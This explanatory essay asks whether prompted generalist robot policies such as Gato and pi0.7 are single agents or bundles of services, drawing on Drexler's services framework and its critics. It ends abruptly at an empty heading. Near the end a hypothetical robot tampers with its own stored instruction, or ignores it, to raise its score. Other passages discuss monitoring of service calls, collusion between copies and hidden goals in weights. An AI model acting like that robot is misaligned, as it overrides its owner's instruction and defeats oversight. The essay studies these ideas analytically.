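# Are task-conditioned generalist policies single agents or bundles of prompted services?

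## How a prompted generalist policy works

A generalist policy is a neural network that performs many different tasks with one set of weights and takes the current task as part of its input. The best-known early example is Gato, from the AI laboratory DeepMind. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) reported that the same network could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. They called it an agent in the title and a "generalist policy" in the abstract, where they explained that its context determines whether it outputs words, joint torques or button presses.

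In everyday use, an agent is something with its own aims, which it keeps from one situation to the next. Gato instead does whichever task its current input picks out. It could equally be described as a bundle of services, in the researcher Eric Drexler's sense of a service as a capability defined by the bounded task it performs for a client. The choice of description affects what to expect from such a system when the prompt is vague, missing, or in conflict with the previous one.

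Some definitions are needed first. A policy is a function from what a system observes to what it does next. Since most learned policies involve chance, the usual notation is a probability, π(a | o): how likely action a is, given observation o. A task-conditioned policy has a further input g, which specifies the task:

π(a | o, g)

For a robot arm at a table, o might be the camera images and joint angles, g might be the sentence "put the bowl on the plate", and a might be a small movement of the arm. If g changes while the table stays the same, the likely movements may change completely. The prompt is the input that supplies g. It can be an instruction, a demonstration, a goal image showing the desired result, or a mixture of these. An episode is one run at a task, from the first observation to success, failure or timeout.

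The formula can describe either one agent or many services. Ten unrelated policies become a single task-conditioned policy if g is a number from one to ten that selects which policy to run. One can also split any task-conditioned policy into a separate policy for each prompt. Deciding between the two descriptions therefore requires evidence about how the network works inside or how it behaves across prompts.

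### Gato, step by step

Reed and colleagues trained Gato on 604 tasks. Of these, 596 were control tasks, including video games, simulated mazes, and simulated and real robot arms, and the other eight were text and image datasets. The simulated control data came from specialist reinforcement-learning agents, each trained to maximise reward on its own task. Reed and colleagues recorded what these agents observed and did, and found it effective to keep only the episodes that reached at least 80% of the expert score.

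Reed and colleagues turned everything into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. They split text into word fragments from a vocabulary of 32,000 and represented each button press as a small integer. They sorted joint angles and torques, which vary continuously, into 1,024 bins, and cut images into a sequence of patches 16 pixels square. Each recorded episode became one long sequence containing the tokens of an observation, a separator, the tokens of the action that followed, the next observation, and so on. They then trained a transformer, the same kind of network as in large language models, to continue such sequences. They limited it to 1.2 billion parameters so it could control a real robot in real time.

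The training loss for a sequence of tokens s₁, s₂, … was

L = − Σ m(l) · log p(s_l | s₁, …, s_{l−1})

where the sum runs over positions l, and m(l) is 1 if the token at that position belongs to a text or to a recorded action, and 0 otherwise. Images and sensor readings therefore served only as input. Training pushed the network to predict what the specialist did next, and put no pressure on it to predict how the game or the robot's surroundings would respond. This is supervised imitation. The formula contains no reward, although rewards had shaped the specialists whose behaviour Gato copied.

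Training adjusts Gato's weights to lower a single loss across all 604 tasks, and nothing computes that loss while Gato plays a game. The loss is low when Gato matches what the source policy for each task did, such as the button presses of the specialist for an Atari game or the arm movements of the stacking policy. A network could in principle acquire a single overarching aim from this kind of training, but the form of the loss gives no reason to think that Gato did.

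The resulting network scored more than half of the expert's score on over 450 of the tasks. (How far the tasks helped or hurt one another in training is a separate matter, on which Gato's results were mixed.)

### How Gato gets its task

The observation alone is often enough to identify the task, as with a screen from an Atari game. But several tasks within one domain may share the same simulated body, kind of observations and possible actions, so the policy needs other information to tell them apart. Reed and colleagues supplied this information with prompts rather than task numbers. They attached prompts to 25% of the training sequences, and each prompt was a stretch of an episode in which the same specialist did the same task. Half of the prompts came from the end of the episode and served as goals, because they showed the completed task. The other half came from random points in the episode.

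The remaining 75% of sequences had no prompt. There the network had to predict the specialist's next action from the history h of observations and actions so far, and the best prediction available is an average over the tasks that fit that history:

π(a | h) = Σ p(g | h) · π(a | h, g)

The sum runs over the possible tasks g, and p(g | h) is the probability of each one given the history h. For an Atari game, nearly all the probability is on one task. If the same simulated body appears in a walking task and a running task, the probability stays divided between them until the history shows which task it is. Without a prompt, Gato therefore defaults to acting roughly like whichever specialist would most plausibly have produced the history so far.

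That default can lead to what Reed and colleagues, following earlier theoretical work, call self-delusion. As Gato runs, its own actions become part of the history. Suppose two tasks look alike and an early action, chosen partly by chance, happens to resemble the second one. The history now looks more like the second task, so the next actions do too, and the network ends up doing something nobody requested. A successful demonstration in the prompt reduces the problem because it fixes g before the first action. The failure looks a little like an agent following its own goal, but that "goal" came from a chance event early in the episode, and a rerun might produce a different one.

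At the start of a run, the software converts a demonstration into tokens and places them, by default the first 1,024, at the start of the sequence, followed by the first observation. Gato then produces an action one token at a time. The software decodes the tokens and sends the action to the game or robot, a new observation comes back, and the cycle repeats.

The context window, the stretch of sequence the network can process at once, is also 1,024 tokens long. One observation with images can use more than a hundred tokens, so in some tasks the window holds ten timesteps or fewer. Gato's stacking robot ran at 20 steps a second, so ten steps would be half a second of a twenty-second episode. Reed and colleagues tried different prompt structures and got very similar results. In early tests in new environments, Gato did not do significantly better with a prompt than without one, and they taught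 it new tasks by retraining it on examples. The prompt seems to have mostly selected among tasks Gato had already learned.

### One control step of a vision-language-action model

Most current robot policies of this type are instead built on a pretrained vision-language model. These policies, called vision-language-action models (VLAs), take camera images and an instruction and output movements. In July 2023 Google announced RT-2, a multimodal language model that it had trained to output robot actions directly. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) compares RT-2's place in robotics to that of GPT-3 among language models.

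A recent example is π0.7, a network of about five billion parameters from the robotics company Physical Intelligence (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). Its two main parts are a vision-language model and an action expert, which generates the movements. The vision-language model has four billion parameters and started out as Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The action expert has 860 million.

Suppose a person has told the robot to peel vegetables. At a given moment, the network receives current images from up to four cameras, frames from the last few seconds, and the positions of the robot's joints. It also receives a prompt that gives the task, "peel vegetables", and the current subtask, "pick up the peeler". The prompt also includes a target length for the episode, a quality score from 1 to 5, a marker for whether the robot is making a mistake, and the type of motor command to use. It may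 also include subgoal images, which show what the cameras should see a few seconds later.

The vision-language part processes all this into activations, the numbers a network computes from a given input. The action expert reads those activations and uses a method called flow matching to produce a chunk of 50 movement steps, which lasts one second on a robot that runs at 50 steps a second. In training, the developers blend a recorded movement with random noise in varying proportions, and the action expert learns which direction leads from the noise to the movement. At run time, it starts with pure noise and takes five steps in the directions it predicts. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 movements, and by then a new chunk based on newer images is ready to replace the rest. Computing a chunk takes between 38 and 127 milliseconds on a single graphics processor.

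π0.7 learned by imitation, as Gato did, but from a less selective set of examples. Ai and colleagues included clumsy demonstrations and outright failures and labelled them as such, which is why the prompt has fields for quality and mistakes. At run time they always ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. The same weights, in other words, have also learned how a poor attempt goes, and the prompt selects the good one. Even the standard of the work is part of what the prompt specifies, where one might have expected a fixed drive in the network to do its best.

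The person who gave the order wrote only a small part of that prompt. A second network, the high-level policy, can supply the subtask and change it as the work proceeds, or a human can do this by talking the robot through the job. A third network, based on an image generator with 14 billion parameters, generates the subgoal images and updates them at least every four seconds. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's announcement of the model, describes it as "a single unified model". That is a fair description of the network that outputs the movements, but a robot peeling a carrot on its own may be running all three networks.

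The earlier π0.5 kept both levels in one network. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, write its output as a product of two steps. With s for the subtask, and g for the overall task as before:

π(a, s | o, g) = π(s | o, g) · π(a | o, s)

The network first generates a subtask that suits the scene and the overall task, then produces movements that suit the scene and the subtask. The overall task g does not appear in the last factor, so when the task is to clean the kitchen, the step that moves the arm depends only on the scene and a subtask such as "pick up the plate".

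### LIBERO

Much of the evidence on how VLAs use their prompts comes from one simulated benchmark. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced 130 tasks for a robot arm, with 50 human demonstrations of each. Each task has a range of starting scenes and a goal, defined as a logical condition such as the bowl being on the plate. The simulation stops once the condition is true. *DIVA* (2026) notes that tests of VLAs normally use 40 of the tasks, in four suites of ten. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot must always put a bowl on a plate, but there are two identical bowls, and the tasks differ in where the right one stands. LIBERO-Object changes the object to pick up. LIBERO-Goal keeps the same objects and layout and changes only what the robot should do with them. LIBERO-Long has longer jobs with several stages.

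The suites differ in how far the scene alone reveals the task. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out that the instruction is redundant by construction in LIBERO-Spatial, because each layout goes with one task. According to *LangForce* (2026), each scene also corresponds to a single task in the Object and Long suites. In LIBERO-Goal, however, ten tasks share one scene. Like Gato without a prompt, a policy without an instruction would average over the possible tasks. If the ten goals were equally likely and the policy settled on one, it would be right about one time in ten. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that their policy succeeded in 95.8% of LIBERO-Goal episodes with language and 9.2% without.

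The average over the four suites, the usual headline figure, is therefore a weak guide to whether a policy uses its instructions. A policy that ignored every instruction but was otherwise perfect could still average 77.5%.

### What "the agent" might refer to

People who call a generalist policy one agent, or deny that it is one, are not always talking about the same thing. They could mean any of at least four things, which do not always coincide in practice.

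Taken most literally, "one network" means one set of weights, a file that does nothing until a computer runs it and that can run in many places at once. Since October 2026 outside developers have been able to upload their own data to Physical Intelligence, fine-tune its models (train them further for a particular job) and run the result on the company's servers. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) lists early users, including a company whose autonomous wheel loader fills dump trucks in Utah and another whose two-armed robot smooths machine parts in San Francisco. Their models have a common origin, but fine-tuning gives each a somewhat different set of weights.

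A running copy is a set of weights loaded on a particular machine. A policy of the form π(a | o, g) keeps nothing from one call to the next except what the surrounding software feeds back to it as input. One copy could therefore control two robots in turn without the work of one affecting the other, and several copies could take turns controlling one robot. If each copy counted as an agent, the two robots would share one agent, and the single robot would have several.

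A prompted policy is easiest to describe as having a goal within a single episode. A robot arm that drops a bowl, reaches for it again and finally sets it on a plate behaves as though its goal were to get the bowl onto the plate. But that goal came from the prompt, and the next prompt may replace it.

The complete robot system includes cameras, motors, the policy, the high-level policy that writes its subtasks, stored records, and perhaps a scheduler that assigns jobs. This system can have a persistent goal, an aim that it carries from one episode to the next whatever the new prompt says, even if the policy network has none. Software that stores an unfinished job and adds it to the robot's instructions the next morning is enough. The location of a persistent goal matters in practice because clearing the scheduler's memory would remove a goal stored there, but not one in the weights, which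 would reappear in every copy.

### Shared machinery and shared goals

The dispute over one agent or many services involves two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether the tasks share weights, representations or skills. The other is whether a single goal explains the policy's behaviour across different tasks and prompts.

Whether two behaviours share machinery and whether they share a goal are separate questions. A policy that puts a bowl on the plate under one prompt and on the stove under another may use the same grasp for both goals, and the grasp doesn't make either one more likely. Conversely, a shop's pricing and advertising programs may share no code and still both serve to raise the shop's profit.

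Using one set of weights for every task doesn't prove that the tasks share machinery, since a large network has room for separate circuits that hardly interact. Experiments are needed to find out how much the tasks share, and they have had some success. A shared goal is harder to detect. Suppose a household robot shuts the kitchen door before every job, whether dishes, laundry or the floor, though no prompt mentions the door. The robot might have one aim across all these jobs, perhaps keeping the cat out, or it might be copying demonstrations in which people always shut the door. Telling the two apart would require changing the circumstances. For instance, one could jam the door and watch whether the robot finds another way to keep the cat out or just pushes at the door and moves on to the dishes.

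## How Drexler's services framework classifies one network with many tasks

Drexler developed the idea of AI services three years before Gato appeared, and he had much larger systems in mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected general intelligence to come from a growing collection of services, such as translation, driving and aircraft design, and he counted developing new services as one of them. He called this collection "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS). He argued against the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that pursues broad aims and keeps improving itself, but his framework includes agents as one kind of product among others. He also warned that people could use the services to build dangerous agents, and that agent-like behaviour could emerge from them by accident.

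Drexler's framework describes collections of AI systems. Gato is a single network that does the work of many, so applying the framework to it takes some interpretation.

### Services are tasks, whatever performs them

Drexler defines services as "tasks performed to serve a client". The client may be a person or another program, as when a navigation app requests a route from a server. The definition covers what gets done but not how. Drexler took this separation from software engineering, where a programmer who calls a routine must know what it does but can ignore how it works.

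On this definition, one network can provide many services, just as one employee can both cook and drive. Putting a bowl on a plate and captioning a photograph are separate services, even if the same weights are used for both. But the definition excludes very little, since even an employee with a secret lifelong ambition provides services. Drexler sets aside autonomous systems whose actions serve no outside client. He thinks these are better described in terms of goals and utility functions, which rank outcomes by number.

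The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), defined a service more narrowly, as an AI system that delivers bounded results for some task, with bounded resources and in bounded time. Gato would provide about 600 services if we count tasks, as Drexler does, but it might be a single service with a very wide remit if we count systems, as Shah does. Some of the disagreement over "one agent or many services" comes from this choice of unit.

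### Why skill and knowledge need not bring goals

Drexler thinks people misjudge AI because the only high intelligence they know evolved in living things. He lists five assumptions that fit organisms but need not fit software: that an advanced AI will exist as an individual, learn from its own experience, develop by modifying itself, exist continuously, and pursue goals in the wider world. Software can instead consist of coordinated components that learn from pooled data. Developers can build and update it, and it can run on demand to perform specific tasks.

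Drexler extends the point to human-like skills. He finds it plausible, as some researchers expect, that general intelligence will require human-like training, with open-ended exploration of a rich environment. But he denies that human-like goals would come with the skills, because learning a bounded task by curiosity or imitation does not produce anything like a life goal, and neither does learning an unlimited number of such tasks. This argument rests on the absence of a mechanism, with no experiment to back it, and it leaves room for goals to arise in some other way. Drexler does see special risks in human-like training, but he attributes them to the skills themselves, because a system that can act flexibly in the physical world or with human information can do harm there directly.

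Drexler treats knowledge similarly, using machine translation as the example. A good translation system needs to know about sport, chemistry and human motives, but its task is to take in one string of text and return another. Drexler describes a Google system in which a single network translated between twelve pairs of languages. It had 278 million parameters, no more than the version for one pair, and its translations were nearly as good as those of the best single-pair systems. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar activations in the network, whatever their language.

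That network is the 2019 report's closest example to Gato. It clearly had shared machinery, and few people would say it had any goal beyond translating the current sentence. But translation is an easy case because the network's output does not affect the next sentence it receives, whereas a robot arm that knocks over a cup changes what it observes next. Drexler left open how many other tasks are as naturally bounded as translation.

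### Five tests, applied to Gato and π0.7

Drexler's arguments suggest five tests for whether a single network is a set of services, though he did not write them as a checklist. The tasks should be bounded, the system should carry no goal from one task to the next, it should run only on demand, its learning should be separate from its acting, and a client should be able to choose among distinct providers.

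Gato and π0.7 both perform bounded tasks, but something outside the network usually determines when a task ends. An Atari episode ends when the game does. In LIBERO, the simulator ends the episode, so the policy never has to detect that the task is complete. A home robot told to "keep the kitchen clean" would have no such endpoint.

A modest task can still leave a system free to use unlimited resources. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that the aim of playing the best possible game of chess could be served by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. He therefore wants the training objective to penalize a system for the resources it uses and for its side effects. Imitating good demonstrations does this roughly, because the loss rises whenever the network departs from what the demonstrator did. Sweeping a glass off the table on the way to the bowl,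 for example, counts as an error. The protection is weakest in situations that no demonstration covers.

It is harder to establish whether the policies carry a goal between episodes. Gato has no memory that could hold one. Its context window covers about half a second of block stacking, and nothing remains once the software clears it. The network that moves π0.7's arms receives only the last few seconds of video. A goal could still be encoded in the weights, which stay the same in every episode, and a list of the services the network provides would not reveal it.

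There is some reason to doubt that a common goal would form there. Drexler describes DeepMind's work on training one system to play many Atari games. The researchers could not add up scores from different games as if they measured a single good, and had to keep adjusting them so that each game gave a useful training signal. The specialists that Gato copied had likewise each maximised their own reward, so they shared no quantity that Gato could have learned from all of them.

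Both systems run on demand. Gato computes an action when the software passes it an observation, and is otherwise idle. π0.7 is idle much of the time even during a task, because it computes each chunk of movement in less time than the arm takes to carry it out, and doesn't run again until the software requests the next chunk.

Drexler points out that an expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve problems brilliantly. Gato and π0.7 are in that position whenever they act, because their weights stay fixed during an episode. Shah objected that a policy with fixed weights might still learn or plan as it runs, if training has taught it to learn from recent experience or if it can write to an external memory. Gato showed little sign of this, since Reed and colleagues had to retrain it to teach it new tasks. A VLA with a long memory might learn more as it runs, and would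 then fit the services framework less well on this point.

Gato fails the last test. Someone who distrusts its block stacking cannot turn to a competitor inside Gato, because every prompt goes to the same weights. π0.7 also fails, because neither of its two helper networks is an alternative source of arm movements. An owner could buy a robot policy from another company, but the services within each policy would still come from one provider.

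### Where the fit is poor

Drexler expected developers to implement different kinds of service, such as language translation, theorem proving and aircraft design, as "substantially distinct computational systems". He doubted that training a single undifferentiated system on radically different tasks would bring much benefit, since researchers at the time struggled to transfer learning even between similar games. He also found it hard to imagine what generalisation by a single system could mean across the full range of human knowledge. Reed and colleagues later trained a single network, Gato, on radically different tasks. Its scores were uneven, but it was at least a small working example of the kind of generalisation Drexler had in mind.

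Gato's development is closer to Drexler's forecast than the finished network is, because the specialists it imitated in simulation were each trained on a single task. Drexler had predicted this kind of focused training, but he expected people to connect the specialists to one another. Reed and colleagues instead trained one set of weights to imitate them all.

π0.7 is a more mixed case. Drexler also wrote that the architecture of complex services would be "neither atomized nor monolithic", which is a fair description of a robot that runs three networks. The earlier π0.5 had put the choice of subtask and the movement into a single network, so the change from one model to the next went towards more division of labour. Two models from one company are not enough to establish a trend.

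Drexler's prediction about off-task abilities has fared worse. He argued that efficient AI systems would be specialised, just as a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers. In his view, unused abilities take up resources, so an optimiser that accounts for resource use will remove them, and an efficient translation system "will never plan a vehicle path". Reed and colleagues did face a resource limit, as they kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time. Yet Gato retains the ability to play Atari games while it is stacking blocks.

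Optimisation removes abilities that the training objective does not reward, but Gato's objective rewarded all 604 tasks, including Atari games. Atari is off-task only relative to a prompt for another task, such as block stacking, and Gato receives that prompt after training has ended. A developer who wanted Drexler's result could fine-tune and compress a copy for block stacking alone. Without that step, a prompted generalist keeps many abilities that its current task does not need.

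Drexler's argument that many agents do not add up to one fits a single multi-task network least well. He allows that each service might behave like a rational agent with its own bounded goal. But there is no standard way to combine the goals of several agents, and game theory shows that rational agents can interact in ways that none of them would choose. A client can also ask one system to propose a plan and another to criticise it. Treating the group as a single agent assumes that the client cannot address its members separately.

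All of this assumes separate providers. Gato uses the same weights whether it is prompted to stack blocks or to caption an image. If those weights encode a mistaken idea of what a bowl looks like, the mistake may affect both tasks. Drexler lists small numbers and similarity, such as shared histories and objectives, among the conditions that make collusion between AI systems easier. Two prompted runs of one network are about as similar as two systems can be. But he adds that a fixed function cannot negotiate or adapt to another system's purposes. Two runs of Gato could therefore make the same error without coordinating, and a critic that shares the proposer's weights is a weaker check than Drexler had in mind.

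Near the end of the report, Drexler describes services in a way that accommodates generalists. He represents every possible task as a point in a space, with similar tasks close together, and each service as a tile covering a region of that space. Broader services are larger tiles, so Gato would be one very large tile.

This keeps Gato inside the framework but makes the framework less useful. Drexler suggested monitoring AI systems by watching which services they call. For example, software that organises food production could trigger a warning if it began to use a service for synthesising neurotoxins. The method depends on a boundary between services, where an observer can see the call. When one network performs both tasks, there is no call to observe, and the observer has to examine the network's activations instead.

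### The objections of 2019

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the framework with Drexler over several months, published one of the first detailed responses, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). His main objection is that services are either powerful and hard to make safe individually, or weak and hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

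Ngo argues for unification by noting that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many AI services need similar faculties, combining them in one system would be more efficient. The gain would be greater if that system could learn new tasks as quickly as a person does, because nobody would have to keep retraining it. Ngo argues that such a system would be the kind of general AI that safety researchers have long worried about, rather than a service.

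The first step of this argument has held up well. Gato and the VLAs do share faculties across tasks, and for roughly the reason the argument gives. Gato offers less support for the second step, because it learned new tasks through retraining. The conclusion also doesn't follow from these two steps alone, since a system that shares its faculties across tasks and learns quickly could still take each task from a prompt and drop it afterwards. Drexler addresses this inference in his argument about human-like skills, and so far nothing in Gato's design contradicts that argument.

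Ngo also doubted that complex tasks divide neatly. Writing the response required keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and Ngo could not see how one service would hold that impression while another wrote the prose. Ngo objected only to modules whose jobs and connections humans must specify or at least understand, because learned connections usually work better. If any useful internal computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be a service too, although a person is plainly an agent.

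That remark helps classify the parts of π0.7. The network that writes subtasks is a service in Drexler's sense, because it passes on phrases such as "pick up the peeler" that a person can read and replace. The action expert is more like a brain lobe by Ngo's standard, because it takes its input from the vision-language model's activations through a learned connection that nobody can simply read.

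In 2019, a commenter on Shah's summary imagined a similar design, in which several services would use one language model and send their training errors back into it so that the whole network of services could learn together. Shah agreed that modular and integrated designs lie on a spectrum, and expected the shared representation to become harder for humans to interpret as the services became more integrated.

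Shah's own objection was that integrated systems would come to outperform structured services. Shah thought deep learning had shown that training a system as a whole, from raw input to final output, works better than assembling it from parts. The shift to whole-system training had happened in computer vision and language, and seemed to be happening in robotics. Shah expected structured services to come first because they need less computing power, and integrated systems to replace them later, task by task.

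Drexler answered by email, and Shah published parts of the reply. Drexler thought that unified agents appeared to have an advantage because they looked simpler than they were, since putting a mechanism inside an opaque box does not remove it. He also repeated that optimising a system for a bounded task constrains the system, even if the task requires wide knowledge and flexible computation.

After the exchange, Shah and Drexler still disagreed about whether future systems would be modular and transparent or integrated and opaque. Shah was not sure that they disagreed much about whether an opaque system would pursue long-term goals of its own. Shah thought it reasonable to predict that such systems would specialise in bounded tasks and would not search widely for long-term plans, though some worry remained that training might produce an optimiser with its own aims inside the network. Shah's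 objection is thus mostly about shared machinery, and even if it is entirely right about Gato, it leaves open whether Gato's tasks share a goal.

The AI safety writer Wei Dai raised a different problem in the comments on the summary. One service might spend an hour making a plan while another carries it out one step at a time. Both are bounded, but if they were connected to each other and to the internet, the combination might be an agent. Shah replied that nobody has trained this combination as a whole towards a long-term goal, and that what it does depends on what someone asks the planner for. A person can also read the plan before it is carried out. A robot that runs a subtask writer and a movement network is a small version of Dai's construction, with plans of a few words each. Shah's reply applies to it as long as the instruction comes from a person and someone can inspect the subtasks.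 The reply would be much weaker if the planner began to write its own instructions for the next day.

### What Drexler changed, and what he kept

Drexler revisited the report in 2023, after large language models had become widely used. He acknowledged that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, and that the new models showed how a single general technology could provide distinct services. In 2019 he had argued that a unified agent would be more complex to build than a set of services, because it would have to contain all their functions. He wrote that the new models undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)".

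Drexler still held to the services view. Developers still adapt general models to particular jobs by fine-tuning them or writing prompts, and the adapted versions are often cheaper and more reliable. As Drexler put it, "Generality facilitates specialization." In 2019 he had treated a service as a computational system, but now, in effect, a service could be a role that a prompt assigns. This version of the framework suits Gato best, since the prompt turns Gato into a block stacker.

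The revision made Drexler less confident about safety. A model that can imitate many kinds of people can also imitate a dangerous agent if suitably prompted, even if it had no dangerous goal beforehand. He now believed that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unified agents would be more valuable or safer than organised groups of task-focused systems.

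Drexler's recent essays hold to this position. A June 2025 essay on specialisation in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, is subtitled "In the emerging AI ecosystem, even being a generalist becomes a specialized role." On that view, a generalist robot policy would be a specialist in whatever the narrower systems do not cover. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, from November 2025, traces common intuitions about intelligence to the fact that every intelligence known before AI had evolved biologically. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide to the newsletter by a longtime reader, describes a deep rejection of anthropomorphism as one cornerstone of his thinking.

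### Will useful tools turn into agents?

Even if today's policies are services, market pressure might push them towards agency. The essayist Gwern Branwen makes the best-known case for this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen argues against the proposal to build only "tool AIs", which give answers and leave all action to humans.

Part of the case is economic. If a human check takes up half the time of each decision, improving the software can at most double the speed of the process. Removing the human therefore becomes more attractive as the software improves. Customers also tend to want the result more than the advice, just as a person who asks for directions wants to arrive and would rather not drive.

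The other part is that agents can be more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and when to consult an outside source, and each choice can improve its answers. Branwen adds a short proof, which treats a tool as an agent that takes no action except to answer. The best agent must therefore be at least as good as the best tool, provided that it has enough data to learn when acting helps.

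Drexler never proposed keeping AI from acting, though this is a strong argument against doing so. One of his standard examples of a service is a self-driving car. A VLA acts many times a second without human approval of each movement, so in Branwen's terms it is already an agent rather than a tool. Its goal can still end with the episode. Removing the human saves time, which gives developers a reason to automate decisions within a task but much less reason to build a system that keeps a goal of its own after the task ends.

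According to Branwen, the danger of agency inside a tool had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating agents. Branwen regards imitation as a form of reinforcement learning from recorded data. This applies directly to Gato, which imitated specialists that reinforcement learning had made goal-directed, so we should expect it to act like an agent within an episode. But Gato imitated hundreds of specialists with different rewards, and the history and the prompt determine which one it resembles at any moment.

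One commenter on Drexler's 2023 update argued that people will build unified agents because they are economically and militarily attractive. In a fast conflict, the commenter argued, an AI that can observe, decide and act from a single overall picture would have an advantage over services that must first consult one another. Another commenter answered that armies prefer cheap drone swarms to the cleverest possible robot dog, and that engineers do not give up testing and static designs just because a new technology is powerful. The first replied that a single picture of the situation matters here, and that an agent can have one without modifying itself.

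Another commenter argued that services may provide everything an economy needs, but an individual who wants more money has a use for an agent that earns it by any available means, with hardly any supervision.

Drexler conceded in 2019 that general AI agents would probably arrive unless someone actively prevented it. He disputes that they are needed and that they should be the default way of thinking about advanced AI. That prediction matters less for classifying Gato than it may seem, because the same network can be used with or without a persistent goal. If someone connects a vision-language-action model to software with a standing instruction to make money, the resulting system has a persistent goal, but the policy inside it may be the same network that peeled carrots earlier.

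### Goals in the prompt or in the weights

A 2023 debate comes closest to addressing one network with many tasks, although its example was GPT-4. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) argues that Drexler's report overlooked foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. If automating each task separately cost a trillion dollars, but a general model cost 999 billion and each adaptation one billion, the first task would cost the same either way and every later one a thousandth as much. The essay still predicts specialised systems, because a large general model costs more to run than a small one compressed for a single job. But it predicts that most of these systems will be derived from a few shared models, so a fault in one shared model may appear in every system derived from it.

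A critic commenting on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* thought that this conceded too little. The critic argued that all copies of ChatGPT have the same values and memories, have no internal factions, and receive the same upgrades. If such a system became dangerous, the critic thought, it would act much more like a single entity than like the economy of separate services Drexler described.

The essay's author replied that a general system is not yet a unified agent. GPT-4 did not coordinate with its copies to pursue long-term aims, and its values varied with the prompt, so it was "just a bounded service", if an unusually broad one. The critic accepted that some of the values came from the prompt but expected them to depend increasingly on the weights, partly because training might instil unintended goals and partly because companies deliberately train their models to have a stable character.

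The prompt for the robot policy π0.7 specifies even the desired quality of the work. But some of a robot's behavior comes from its training data. If the people who recorded the demonstrations always shut the kitchen door first, that habit is in the weights, and a new instruction about the dishes may not remove it.

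## Formal definitions of agency applied to prompted policies

Whether a habit in the weights, such as shutting the kitchen door before every job, counts as a goal depends on how we define a goal. The best-known formal definition comes from expected-utility theory. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and an agent chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted average. Standard theorems show that an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions, such as not preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, acts as if it were maximising some utility function.

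Every policy maximises some single utility function, so asking whether a prompted policy does so cannot settle whether it is one agent or a bundle of services.

### Why one utility function is always available

Take the ten unrelated policies that become a single task-conditioned policy when a number g selects which one to run. If policy number g maximises its own utility function U_g, the combined policy maximises

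U(x, g) = U_g(x)

where x is the outcome. This is a single function with the prompt as one of its arguments, but all we did to get it was write ten functions on one line. The ten policies need not share any machinery or any aim.

A similar construction covers policies that have no aims at all. Let h be a history of observations and actions, and define

U(h, g) = 1 if every action in h is one the policy would take under prompt g, and 0 otherwise.

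A policy maximises a function that gives the highest score to exactly what the policy already does. If the policy picks at random among several actions, the function gives all of them the highest score, and the policy is one of many that maximise it. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. Drexler also remarked that trivial agents satisfy the axioms of rational choice.

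Rohin Shah concluded that coherent preferences do not imply goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* uses the same reasoning to argue that coherence rules out no behaviour, because a utility function could rank whatever history we observe above all others. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* agrees that the argument is technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

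Training may supply such a connection. If developers reward a system for its results, running in circles will waste energy and score badly, so training will tend to remove it. A utility function that assigns high value to running in circles is then unlikely, though still possible in theory. This reply is weaker for Gato, because imitation training compares each action with a recorded one and doesn't score the result.

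### A robot that can change its own instruction

Utility functions are more informative once we specify which outcomes count. Suppose a robot can either wipe a table, which it does successfully with probability 0.9, or fold a shirt, which it does successfully with probability 0.4. Its owner tells it to fold the shirt, but the robot can also change its own stored instruction. A success adds 1 to its utility, and changing the instruction subtracts 0.05. There are three ways to define success.

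| What the robot does | Success at the original instruction | Success at the final instruction | Success at wiping only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folds the shirt | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Wipes the table and leaves the instruction alone | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Changes the instruction to wiping, then wipes | −0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

An obedient robot, scored by the original instruction, folds the shirt and has an expected score of 0.4. An opportunistic robot, scored by whatever instruction is in force at the end, changes the instruction and has an expected score of 0.85. A fixated robot, scored only on whether the table is clean, ignores the instruction and has an expected score of 0.9. Since the instruction doesn't affect its score, it has no reason to accept a penalty for changing it.

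Only the fixated robot has an aim independent of the prompt. The opportunistic robot still takes its target from an instruction, but it has a reason to tamper with that instruction whenever the penalty for changing it is less than 0.5, the difference between the two success rates. Each robot maximises one utility function, and all three behave identically if the owner asks for a clean table. If the software locks the instruction, the obedient and opportunistic robots also behave identically when the owner asks for a folded shirt.

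A policy trained by imitation need not have any of these utilities. Suppose the people who recorded its demonstrations folded shirts when asked and never edited an instruction. The policy will probably fold the shirt, as the obedient robot does, but it would keep attempting the same folds even if changing the instruction carried no penalty. If a few recordings showed someone swapping a difficult instruction for an easy one, the policy might do so about as often as the demonstrators did, regardless of the penalty. Because it imitates the recordings, its behaviour tracks the numbers in the table only as far as the demonstrators' behaviour did.

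### How well a goal predicts behaviour

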